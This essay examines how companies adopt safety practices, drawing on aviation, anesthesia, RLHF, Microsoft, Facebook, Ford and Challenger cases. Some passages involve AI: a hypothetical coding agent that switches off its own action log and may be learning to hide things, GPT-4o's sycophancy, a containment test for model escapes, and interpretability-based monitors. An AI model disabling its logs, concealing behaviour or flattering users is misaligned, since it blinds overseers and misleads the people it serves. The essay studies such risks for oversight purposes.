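The evidence on unclear goals is mixed. OpenAI's swings between usage and safety in 2025 suggest that it learned how much sycophancy it would tolerate only by releasing a model that had too much. But a company can want both usage and safety without being unclear about its goals. Companies that sell to hundreds of millions of people have some very clear goals, including revenue, whereas universities, for which Cohen and colleagues built the garbage can model, have none as definite.

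The label "organized anarchy" fits an AI developer's early choice of which safeguards to research and try, where people are free to start projects, better than it fits a formal release review. *Structure, Skill, and Ambition in Organizational Problem Solving*, which extends the garbage can model, finds that an organized anarchy does better than a bureaucracy when its members are equally competent, and that a bureaucracy does better when problems need specialists. Many safety problems need specialists, but a bureaucracy has to send each problem to the right one, which is hard when the problem is new.

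### The ground-proximity warning

In the late 1960s an engineer named Don Bateman began working on a device to warn pilots when they were about to fly into the ground. It used the aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the terrain. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, a few airlines had begun installing such devices voluntarily by the early 1970s, but most had not.

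The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents but can't write rules, had been asking for something similar for years. In 1969 it recommended audible and visible altitude warnings. The FAA, which writes the rules, replied that it already required an alert when pilots approached an altitude they had selected, but the Board found that this alert didn't show pilots how close they were to the ground on final approach. In November 1971 the Board asked for a ground-proximity warning device. The FAA answered that "the present instruments and procedures are safe and adequate", provided that crews maintained proper cockpit discipline. That December, NTSB (1971) recommended requiring the device on all airliners, and the FAA held to its position.

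In its April 1972 report on another crash, the NTSB replied that in several such accidents something unusual had distracted the crew from watching their altitude. A device that works only when pilots are paying attention would not have helped those crews. Still, the NTSB now asked the FAA only to "evaluate the need" for the warning, less than it had asked for in December.

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975) gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft had a warning horn connected to its radio altimeter, but Flight Safety Foundation reports that it first sounded about six seconds before impact.

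The FAA's rule requiring ground-proximity warnings on large airliners is dated December 18, 1974, 17 days after the crash. It gave airlines until December 1, 1975 to comply. The Board did not formally establish the cause until it adopted its report in November 1975, almost a year after the FAA had chosen its remedy. This fits the narrower version of the garbage can theory well, because the device had existed for years and the FAA had previously turned it down.

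AOPA says the crash finally spurred the FAA to act, but the FAA credits studies of earlier accidents and the Board's recommendations. Seventeen days is also very fast for a regulator that normally publishes a proposal and collects comments first. The FAA may have been preparing the rule before the crash, in which case the crash affected its timing more than its content. The FAA could also have learned from experience with the device since 1971, and a careful regulator might have waited for that experience. In the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, a 1975 amendment that set technical standards for the device, one commenter says that equipment already in use had proved effective over many flight hours.

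That commenter was complaining on behalf of the airlines that had installed the device early. Some of their equipment did not meet the new standard, and the FAA gave them until January 1977 to modify or replace it. A company that adopts a practice before regulators define it risks paying twice, so it has a sensible reason to wait.

The device succeeded on large aircraft, but regulators were slow to require it on small ones. The NTSB recommended it in October 1986 for all turbine aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. The FAA's requirement for those aircraft took effect in April 1992, more than 17 years after its rule for large airliners. The manufacturer said the device would have warned the crew about 28 seconds before impact in one of three accidents that the NTSB cited. Costs and benefits can explain some of this delay, since one device protects fewer people on a small aircraft. But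 they don't easily explain why the FAA rejected the device for large airliners in 1971 and required it three years later, unless the trials in between had persuaded the agency.

### Monitoring patients under anesthesia

Anesthesiologists took a similar step without waiting for a regulator. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1986) describes rules that Harvard's nine teaching hospitals adopted in 1985. Someone qualified had to stay in the operating room throughout. Staff had to check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, monitor the heart's electrical activity, breathing and circulation continuously, and use alarms that sounded if a breathing tube came loose or the oxygen ran low.

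Many anesthesiologists already did most of what the standards made mandatory, and much of it was cheap. The danger was also already known. In *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps* (1978), Cooper and colleagues had collected 359 incidents and attributed 82 percent of them to human error.

The new element was a committee with a reason to act. Anesthesia accounted for a disproportionate share of malpractice payments by the hospitals' joint insurer, and a 1982 television program had alarmed the public about deaths under anesthesia. The committee reviewed the insurer's claims and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of the injuries. Problemistic search explains this better than the garbage can model, because the committee started from the losses and studied cases to find a remedy that fit them. The garbage can model still helps explain why the committee could act so fast, since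 the committee did not have to invent anything.

The case also counts against a strict cost-benefit view, which predicts that hospitals would have required cheap, effective practices much earlier. That view could still be right if nobody knew how effective the practices were. Even after the standards were adopted, the evidence for them was weaker than their reputation suggests. In a study published in 1989, Eichhorn counted ten serious accidents caused solely by anesthesia among 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards, and one among 244,000 afterward. The rate fell from 1 in 75,700 to 1 in 244,000, but if the danger had not changed, there would still be about a 21 percent chance of finding at most one of the 11 accidents in the later group.

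Harvard's 1985 rules also did not require pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and measure oxygen in the blood. The devices had recently come onto the American market, and the rules accepted them as one way to monitor a patient. The Harvard committee required only methods that most of its members already used. The American Society of Anesthesiologists made pulse oximeters part of its own standards from 1990.

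### Training from human feedback

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method that later made chatbots commercially useful. They wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognize but can't easily define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each clip a score *r*. In its simplest form, the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

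*e*^(*r*_A) / (*e*^(*r*_A) + *e*^(*r*_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The researchers adjusted the scores until its predictions matched people's answers, then trained the robot to earn high scores. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI had a different problem after it began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The model had learned to continue text, so it often failed to do what customers asked. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the safety researchers' method to this problem. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though the new model was more than 100 times smaller. For the full-sized model,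 the feedback training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made these models the default for customers in January 2022 and said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. It used a similar method for ChatGPT that November.

RLHF is a clear example of a solution that existed before the problem it solved. But the streams of problems and solutions were not independent. The researchers had moved from robots to language models by 2019, and some of them worked at the company that would sell those models. Cost and benefit also explain OpenAI's decision well, since the method was cheap and customers liked the results. The garbage can model better explains why the company had this method ready and not another. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano argued that training models to imitate good examples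 would have worked nearly as well for products at the time. Ouyang and colleagues did find that people preferred models trained on feedback to ones trained only on examples, so the method had an advantage besides good timing.

Its success in products did not solve the safety problem that motivated it. People who can compare two backflips can't reliably compare two answers when they don't know which is correct. They also tend to reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A company that adopts a safety technique for commercial reasons will naturally tune it for what customers want, so adoption alone is weak evidence of how much safer the models have become.

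### Interpretability tools as monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, aimed for years to explain a model's workings fully, which would in principle let people check whether it was deceiving them. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team would shift its focus to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model had proved difficult, but the team was making better progress at turning a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic was already using such tools to build monitors for its deployed models, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a main defense.

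Here too, a technique developed for one purpose found another use. Monitors need a way to detect harmful intentions that don't show up in what a model writes, and the interpretability team had tools that might do it. Unlike the two problems in the simulated company, which drifted, the team looked at which of its methods were working and deliberately moved toward a use for them, as a manager weighing benefits against drawbacks would.

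No public evidence connects the team's change of plans to Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei revealed three days before the announcement. That news gave people with nearly finished safety tools an unusually good occasion to offer them, but a research team can't rethink its plans in three days. The team's own reason, that some methods were producing results and others weren't, is enough to explain the change. In the terms used for other practices, these monitors are at the tried stage, since Anthropic has not said publicly that it requires them or that their findings could stop a release.

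## Employees who promote a practice from inside

Even when a safeguard already exists, somebody has to bring it to a manager who can approve it. In the garbage can model, decisions depend on who turns up at a meeting and what they bring, but the model explains little about how people win support there. Organization researchers call this work issue selling, meaning employees' efforts to get senior managers to attend to an issue and act on it. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford argued that an issue becomes important to a company only when people persuade their managers that it is, and that many employees are trying to do this at once.

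### From a worry to a proposal

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer notices that the company's coding agent sometimes switches off the log of its own actions. The engineer also suspects, but can't show, that training is teaching the agent to hide things. There is time and goodwill for only one campaign, so the engineer picks the logs.

Next, the engineer chooses how to frame the request. The engineer could present the missing logs as a safety problem, as a nuisance for programmers hunting bugs, or as a broken promise to business customers who need records. An executive who worries about sales will probably respond best to the last framing. Then the engineer gathers allies, starting with the head of security, whose team relies on the same logs. It is better to make the request just after a customer complains about a missing record than in the week before a launch. Finally, the engineer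 includes a solution in the request, a small program that keeps a second copy of the log where the agent can't reach it.

In practice the steps overlap, and some people start with the solution. In a study published in 2001, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe successful and failed attempts to interest top management in an issue, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. In 82 accounts, the managers described packaging an issue (for example, as a business plan or by connecting it to another goal), involving colleagues and superiors, and managing the process, which included reading up on the subject first and judging when to persist. To do these things well, they needed to know who cared about what, how the hospital usually handled proposals, and what its leaders were trying to achieve.

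All of this evidence comes from one hospital and relies on people's memories. A manager who got a new budget may credit careful preparation, and one who didn't may blame the timing. Ashford and James Detert later listed tactics for managers, including suggesting specific fixes for any problem they raise. In the University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, Ashford says managers who use the tactics succeed more often than those who don't. But capable managers might both use more of the tactics and have better ideas.

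Safety is harder to promote when a company's main business is something else. In *Selling Issues with Solutions*, Alt and Craig (2016) consider employees who promote social causes inside for-profit companies. They cite earlier case studies in which many such efforts failed because they lacked a workable solution, and they criticize researchers for confusing how people talk about an issue with how they devise a solution. They advise fitting the proposal to the values of both the company and the particular manager, which may differ. For example, an executive who privately worries about AI risk still has to defend a budget to colleagues who don't. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, so it can suggest why a solution helps but not how much.

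### How managers react to suggestions

Experiments show more clearly what an employee risks by speaking up. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging suggestions, which aim to change how an organization does things, with supportive ones, which defend it. It reported three studies, summarized by the Institute for Public Relations. In the first, at 281 restaurants, managers who spoke up supportively got better performance ratings from their supervisors, and those who challenged existing practice more often got poor ones. In the second, 45 business students and professionals played a manager reading an employee's suggestion. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less inclined to accept the idea. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supply of a new music department for a bookstore chain,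 and challengers again got lower ratings and less support.

Most proposals for a new safety practice are challenging in this sense, because they ask people to change how they work. NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) describes a newer study that found a similar pattern in a workplace survey and an experiment. Leaders felt more threatened by employees who challenged them and gave those employees less freedom, but they felt less threatened when the challenger had also been helping with the leader's work. An engineer who has spent a month fixing a product team's bugs may therefore get a better hearing from that team's manager than one who comes only to inspect the team's work.

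Warning about a harm is even riskier than suggesting an improvement. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of research on what happens after employees speak up, distinguishes between the two. Both may be well meant, but a listener who feels accused can easily miss the good intention. The same discovery may lead an employee to say "our agent is hiding what it does" or "we could keep a second copy of the log," and the second is easier for a listener to accept.

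In three laboratory studies, Steven Whiting and colleagues (2012) tested whether employees who speak up are rated better when they also recommend a solution. They also varied the employee's expertise and trustworthiness, the tone and timing of the message, and the organization's attitude to speaking up. Participants tended to give higher performance ratings to employees who offered a solution. Most of the effects in these studies were indirect, operating through how much participants liked the employee, whether they thought the employee meant well, and whether they found the suggestion constructive.

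These results support attaching a solution, but they concern the speaker's reputation, and a manager can think well of an engineer and still turn down the proposal. Nieberle and Fladerer similarly criticize researchers across the field for using "endorsement" to cover many different reactions by managers, so that thanking someone for an idea and paying for it would both count. According to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), experts and people with high status get better reactions, so the speaker may matter as much as the message. These people are also the most likely to have a finished solution to offer.

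### What a finished solution changes

There are at least four reasons for a manager to prefer a finished solution to a bare problem:

- It requires less search, because somebody has already found a fix.
- Its cost is known, at least roughly, so the manager is not agreeing to an open-ended commitment.
- It has an owner, usually the employee who built it, who will answer for it if it breaks.
- Its result is visible. The manager can watch it work, and can show it to others.

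A fix that an employee has already found can be worth building even if it would not have been worth searching for. Suppose fixing a coding agent's logs is worth 12 weeks of staff time to the company. If nobody has a fix, looking for one will take 5 weeks with an even chance of success, and building it will take another 4. On average the company loses a week (0.5 × (12 − 4) − 5 = −1), so a manager should leave the problem alone. If an engineer has already found the fix, the company gains 12 − 4 = 8 weeks by building it. If the engineer has built it too, the company gains all 12.

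The manager in this example calculates correctly every time, so a preference for finished solutions doesn't by itself show that managers are short of attention. But the engineer spent 5 weeks searching for a fix, a bet that loses on average, and for each engineer who finds one, another spends the same 5 weeks and finds nothing. A company that waits for finished solutions relies on employees to make such bets, on evenings and weekends or during time meant for other work.

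### Microsoft before the worms

Microsoft's security program shows what advocates can achieve when their methods are ready before a crisis. In the late 1990s the company made its products mainly for people who wanted more features, and attackers regularly broke into them. In April 1999 two employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, circulated an internal paper, *The Threats to Our Products*. It gave programmers a checklist called STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of attack: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team could check each part of a design for all six.

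The same year, Microsoft bought the maker of PREfix, a tool that searches source code for errors without running it. A small group called the Secure Windows Initiative trained and advised Windows developers. Michael Howard, a member of the group, wrote *Writing Secure Code* with his colleague David LeBlanc, and the book came out at the end of 2001. By then Microsoft had a method for finding threats, a tool for finding bugs and a textbook, but product teams were largely free to ignore them.

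In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. It infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, though Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. The research firm Gartner then advised companies hit by both worms to look immediately for alternatives to Microsoft's web server, so the security problem now threatened sales. Howard later recalled that he and LeBlanc explained security flaws to Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, and gave him a copy of their book not long before Gates took up the subject publicly.

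Bill Gates sent his "Trustworthy Computing" memo to all Microsoft employees on January 15, 2002. He wrote that when the company faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The next month the Windows division stopped work on new features. Every Windows engineer took security training, and teams modeled threats to their components, reviewed code and tested for flaws. In July, Gates told customers that the push had put the work of more than 8,500 engineers on hold, taken nearly twice as long as the planned month, and cost more than $100 million.

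The push became a standing practice in 2004, when Microsoft made the Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most products that handle sensitive data or connect to the internet. Steve Lipner, who ran the program, and Howard described its steps in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Staff train every year, model threats during design, scan the code as they write it, and test it before release. A central security team does a final review near the end. If that team and the product group can't agree, the product ships only if senior executives approve it. The advocates' methods went from being tried to being required, with the power to stop a release, in about five years, mostly in the two and a half years after the memo.

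### Whether Microsoft's software became safer

Microsoft counted the vulnerabilities that became public after each release and compared products from before and after the program.

| Product | Period after release | Vulnerabilities | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP (2001) | 1 year | 119 | |
| Windows Vista (2006) | 1 year | 66 | −45% |
| SQL Server 2000 | 3 years | 34 | |
| SQL Server 2005 | 3 years | 3 | −91% |

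These are large improvements, and the database result would be hard to explain by chance. But nearly everything in this account comes from Microsoft employees, including Howard, Lipner and Jeff Jones, who compiled the Windows comparison. All three had reason to think well of the program. The counts also depend on how hard outsiders looked for vulnerabilities. Vista was unpopular, and attackers prefer widely used software, which would make Vista seem safer than it was. But many more people were hunting for vulnerabilities in 2007 than in 2001, which would make it seem less safe than it was.

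In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in several versions of Windows. One of them was Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released only four months earlier, after it had gone through the entire security push. Engineers had reviewed millions of lines of code for two months without finding the flaw. Blaster probably did more than the advocates to persuade Microsoft that the push had to become permanent. The program most likely reduced vulnerabilities substantially, but the size of the reduction can't be determined precisely from Microsoft's own counts.

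Worms and customer complaints would have forced Microsoft to respond even without the advocates, but it might have settled for faster patches. The advocates could influence the kind of response because Gates could order thousands of engineers to start within weeks, using methods that colleagues had already written down. The company spent $100 million on the work in two months, so the advocates did not succeed because their solution was cheap.

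### Ethics staff in technology companies

AI ethics teams tried something similar from the late 2010s, without a crisis of that size behind them. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations. Much of the work the practitioners described was a reaction to bad publicity or a customer's question. It often depended on individuals who did it on top of their official jobs, with little reward and no agreed way to measure success. The practitioners hoped that ethics reviews would become an ordinary part of building a product and that someone senior would be accountable for the results.

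In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to put ethics reviews in place. The paper calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because, like founders of a business, they had to create demand for what they offered. Three obstacles came up repeatedly. Product launches took priority. Companies rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations scattered the colleagues whom advocates had spent months winning over. Daily practice differed from official policy, and the people who raised problems did so at personal risk, especially those from marginalized groups.

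A finished solution largely avoids these obstacles. An ethics review with no agreed measure has no visible result, and it loses its owner whenever the company reorganizes. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's coauthors, later led a machine learning ethics team at Twitter, which the company cut in November 2022. But both studies rely on advocates' accounts of their own difficulties. A product manager who had turned one of them down might have described the request as vague and open-ended.

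Ethics staff in those years worked mostly on problems such as unfair treatment by ordinary products, so the findings may not carry over to people who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. These testers often have quantitative results to present, and since 2023 several developers have made their tests a formal part of release decisions. There are few interview studies of them. They are also still few in number. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people. The total depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work, but even several times that number would be a small minority of employees.

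### Ten people in a careless company

*Ten people on the inside*, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published in January 2025, gives a hopeful account of what a very small minority, about ten worried employees, could achieve at a careless company. Shlegeris imagines the company as a "do-ocracy", where people who want something done are fairly free to do it themselves. In this scenario, the ten keep their jobs because leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

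Shlegeris thinks ten employees promoting safety from inside a developer could reduce the risk substantially, and that ten is much better than none. They could gather evidence of danger, install safeguards, or research how to make models trustworthy. Any safeguard must be cheap and require almost no work from other teams, who would otherwise have it removed. It can still use a complicated technique if the ten handle all the complexity themselves. Outsiders could help by developing methods that the ten can bring into the company.

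Other researchers mostly discussed whether this is possible. One, drawing on experience at Google, objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder, since even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. The same commenter allowed a partial exception for monitoring the company's internal use of its models, if the ten read the records afterward instead of blocking actions as they happen. Others pointed out that the company might keep information from the ten, learn to stop hiring people like them, or give its most important project to a small trusted group that excludes them.

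They also argued about computing power. Shlegeris imagined the ten having 3 percent of the company's total. An equal share for ten out of a thousand researchers would be 1 percent, but the commenter from Google thought 0.3 percent more realistic, because a careless company would value their work less than other people's. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. At that rate, if the ten spent everything on monitoring, 3 percent would let them cover models using 15 percent of the company's computing power, and 0.3 percent would let them cover 1.5 percent. They could watch the most dangerous runs, if they knew which those were, or cover more runs with a monitor that needs less computing power. The commenter agreed that 0.3 percent was still enough for useful work.

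The results also depend on who the ten are. Shlegeris conceded that some of them would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which he called atypical among AI safety people, though not absent. A group chosen at random from safety researchers would probably do worse. Such people may also leave. In the discussion, Shlegeris said that most of the people he had talked to who left AI companies over their lack of caution had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advised people against leaving if the company had very few safety staff.

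By 2026 he was "less into this theory of change," he wrote for Redwood Research, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to give up more for safety. He still thought it reasonably likely that a few insiders using techniques that require little from the company would be an important source of safety. Planning around the company's constraints had been good discipline for him, because staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things. But he worried that it had also biased him toward thinking about how best to use weak influence rather than how to bring about major changes.

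The original argument is sound for practices that one team can run alone. Ten people can get such a practice tried and have it working if managers ever want it. They are less likely to get it made compulsory, because a rule that binds other teams will almost always make those teams' work harder. Microsoft's security advocates spent years in roughly this position before the worms, and the rest of the company was bound only when Gates ordered it.

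### Facebook's ranking proposals

Some advocates at Facebook had evidence, a working fix and access to the chief executive, and still lost. In January 2018 the company changed its formula for ranking News Feed posts to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described the formula from internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. Posts that provoked arguments scored well, and Facebook's data scientists soon reported that the change was rewarding outrage.

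One fix that Facebook employees proposed was to stop boosting posts that the system predicted people would reshare in long chains. The company made this change for posts about health and civic matters. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, took proposals for wider changes to Mark Zuckerberg. According to her notes, he did not want to extend the fix to other kinds of posts if it meant a "material tradeoff" with the company's measure of interactions.

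An earlier proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the spread of posts that extremely active users favored. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that Zuckerberg approved it at a fifth of the proposed strength and asked staff not to bring him something like it again. Executives worried that the proposal would penalize legitimate users who posted a lot. Facebook also disputed that its ranking was the source of people's divisions.

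Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"*, report that a Facebook employee warned in 2017 that giving emoji reactions extra weight might favor controversial posts and let in more spam and abuse. A colleague answered that this was possible, but Facebook kept the extra weight. In 2018 it cut the weight of an angry reaction from five points to four. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse. Facebook cut the weight to one and a half points in 2020, and to zero that September. Afterward users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and according to an internal document they were as active as before.

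So a known downside can work against an advocate. Managers rejected the reshare fix because they could see in advance that it would reduce activity, a measure they cared about. The emoji change turned out not to reduce activity. The cost-benefit explanation predicts both outcomes, if the benefits that count are the company's. It explains the delay less well, since a change that didn't reduce activity was available from the start but took three years. Nobody had measured the effect on activity in 2017, when the warning was a worry without data or a tested alternative.

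### The proposals nobody remembers

People write histories of successful campaigns, which could make having a working fix seem more important to a proposal's success than it is. Suppose employees at a company make 100 safety proposals, 60 with a working fix and 40 without. Managers adopt one in ten of each kind, so having a fix makes no difference to a proposal's chances. They adopt six proposals with a fix and four without, then tell engineers to build the four missing fixes. A historian who later studies the ten adopted practices finds a working fix behind every one and concludes that a fix is essential.

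This objection applies to Microsoft's story. Its staff wrote about STRIDE and *Writing Secure Code* because those methods succeeded, and whatever other security ideas circulated in 1999 are mostly forgotten. The experiments by Burris and by Whiting and colleagues avoid the problem because the researchers recorded every reaction, good or bad. The hospital study partly avoids it by including failures. The Facebook documents also help, since many of them became public through Frances Haugen, a former product manager who copied them, rather than through an official history. But they have the opposite bias. Haugen and the reporters were looking for decisions that reflected badly on the company, so proposals that managers quietly accepted are probably missing.

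A fair test would need a list of every safety proposal at a company over several years, noting whether each had a working fix when managers first saw it. Companies could compile one from their own planning records. The evidence so far suggests only that a finished solution probably improves an advocate's chances, by an unknown amount, when it does little harm to the measures managers watch or when a crisis has made them willing to accept more.

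### Problems without a ready fix

Advocates may also win more often because they give up on the hardest problems before they start. The engineer with the coding agent chose to raise the problem of missing logs rather than the suspicion that training was teaching the agent to hide things. If the company adopts the second copy of the log, the campaign will count as a success even though nobody will have looked at the training. Shlegeris's ten people face the same temptation to give up on any technique that would inconvenience another team. He later worried that he had limited his thinking too much to what people with little influence could do, which suggests that the temptation affects those who plan such work as well as those who do it.

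Ashford and Detert's advice to suggest specific fixes makes sense for an individual who wants to be heard, but if a whole company made it a rule, managers wouldn't learn about dangers that no employee can fix alone. This mattered less at Microsoft, because programmers understood in principle how to remove most of the flaws. AI developers don't yet know how to make sure a model has the aims they intended, so no employee can propose a complete fix for that problem.

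An employee can often contribute a measurement. Shlegeris includes gathering evidence of danger among the tasks for his ten people, and it may need less permission than a safeguard that affects other teams' work. The 2019 analysis of angry reactions at Facebook solved nothing by itself, but it gave people who wanted a lower weight evidence for their concern. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, even a crude sycophancy test would have given managers a number to consider alongside the expert testers' doubts. But the model might have passed the test, which would have given managers another reason to release it.

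## When a concern reaches senior decision-makers

Employees who measure a danger usually can't decide what the company does about it, so they have to escalate the concern or decision to someone with more authority. At a large AI developer, an engineer's warning may go through a team lead, a director and a vice president before it reaches anyone who can delay a release, and any of these managers can stop the warning without meaning to.

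### How a warning travels

Somebody first has to notice something odd and decide that it is abnormal rather than routine. That person weighs the personal risk of speaking up and either reports the problem or keeps quiet. Each manager who receives the report shortens it, then acts on it, passes it on or drops it.

A concern may be unlikely to reach senior decision-makers even if it has a fair chance of getting through each step. Suppose an engineer has an 80 percent chance of noticing a fault, a 50 percent chance of classifying it as abnormal and a 60 percent chance of reporting it. Three managers then each have a 70 percent chance of passing it on. The chance that it reaches senior decision-makers is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7³, or about 8 percent. If the engineer could write directly to them, it would be 24 percent. Real steps aren't independent, because a frightening photograph or an angry customer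 improves the odds at all of them.

A warning may also reach senior decision-makers without its caveats. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon pointed out that people in a hierarchy draw conclusions from evidence and then pass on only the conclusions. They called this uncertainty absorption.

| Writer | Message |
|---|---|
| Engineer | No escapes in 20 runs, which is too few to rule out a rate of one in ten |
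| Team lead | No escapes in 20 runs |
| Director | The model passed containment testing |
| Launch summary | Containment: green |

If the model really escapes in one run out of ten, the team still has a 12 percent chance of seeing no escapes in 20 runs (0.9²⁰). Only the engineer's message allows for that possibility. Nobody wrote anything false, but an executive who reads "green" can't tell that the rating rests on 20 runs and has to trust whoever wrote the summary. March and Simon concluded that the people who summarize information gain considerable influence over the decision. Companies need them because no executive has time to read every test log.

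### Ford's recall coordinator

Dennis Gioia joined Ford in 1972 as a business school graduate who had protested against the Vietnam War and hoped to change companies from inside. A year later he was coordinating the company's recalls and recommending new ones. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992), he explains how he twice voted against recalling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision.

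Gioia inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety. A colleague said the office had time only to "put out the big fires and spit on the little ones". Gioia treated a case as a problem if reports were frequent or if he could trace the failure to a cause. There were few Pinto reports, and the failures they described had no obvious cause. One report came with photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died, and he filed it without marking it as special.

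Gioia later saw a burned Pinto at a Ford depot and was so appalled that he put the case up for review. His colleagues wondered why he had raised it, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall. They didn't know that Ford had crash-tested 11 of the cars before production and that eight had suffered potentially catastrophic tank ruptures. The other three had modifications to protect the tank. When these results reached Gioia's office, staff compared the Pinto with competitors' small cars, found it "merely the worst of a bad lot", and again voted against a recall.

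Gioia blames what psychologists call scripts, mental routines that people use to recognize a kind of case and decide what to do about it. He couldn't have done the job without them, but his didn't cover ethics or rare, unexplained fires. Anyone who recommended too many recalls also risked a reputation as a "bleeding heart". Ford's lawyers had forbidden the word "problem" and told staff to write "condition" instead, which further discouraged alarm.

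Habit explains the first vote better than the second. By the second vote, the staff had seen the crash tests and thought about what they meant. They chose competitors' cars as their standard, which makes any danger common to the whole industry look normal. Gioia would answer that the standard came from his script, but that is hard to check, and he admits that his analysis might look self-serving. One good piece of evidence that he was sincere is that he owned a Pinto the entire time and then sold it to his sister.

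Nothing in Gioia's account suggests that anyone at Ford's meetings about recalling the Pinto calculated the value of a life, although the usual story is that the company weighed lives against dollars. A company memo did put the cost of an $11 fix for 12.5 million vehicles at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million, counting $200,000 for each life saved. But the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that Ford wrote the memo for regulators, about fires after rollovers and not rear-end collisions in the Pinto. Gioia repeats the common view that Ford used it to justify keeping the tank. Cost did affect the design, since Ford wanted the car to cost no more than $2,000 and was reluctant to add even $11. Ford recalled the cars in 1978, after federal regulators had declared them defective.

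### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and cold made the rubber less able to seal. NASA's booster managers attacked the argument, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, during which one executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

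The presidential commission that investigated the accident, and much of the press, concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls that she also expected a typical case of misconduct when she began her research, but found that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". For example, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, commission members had thought NASA was recklessly waiving its safety requirements, but managers were using a formal waiver procedure.

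Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains the decision as the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard as normal. On earlier flights, hot gas had caused O-ring damage that the design did not allow for. Each time, staff recorded the danger, studied it, formally accepted the risk and launched again. The fixes seemed to work because "the shuttle kept returning", as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* puts it. Staff compared new damage with what they had accepted before rather than with the original design. If reviewers always accept damage up to a fifth worse than last time, after five rounds they could accept damage about two and a half times as bad as at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49), without any single increase looking large. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after accepting a different kind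 of recurring damage.

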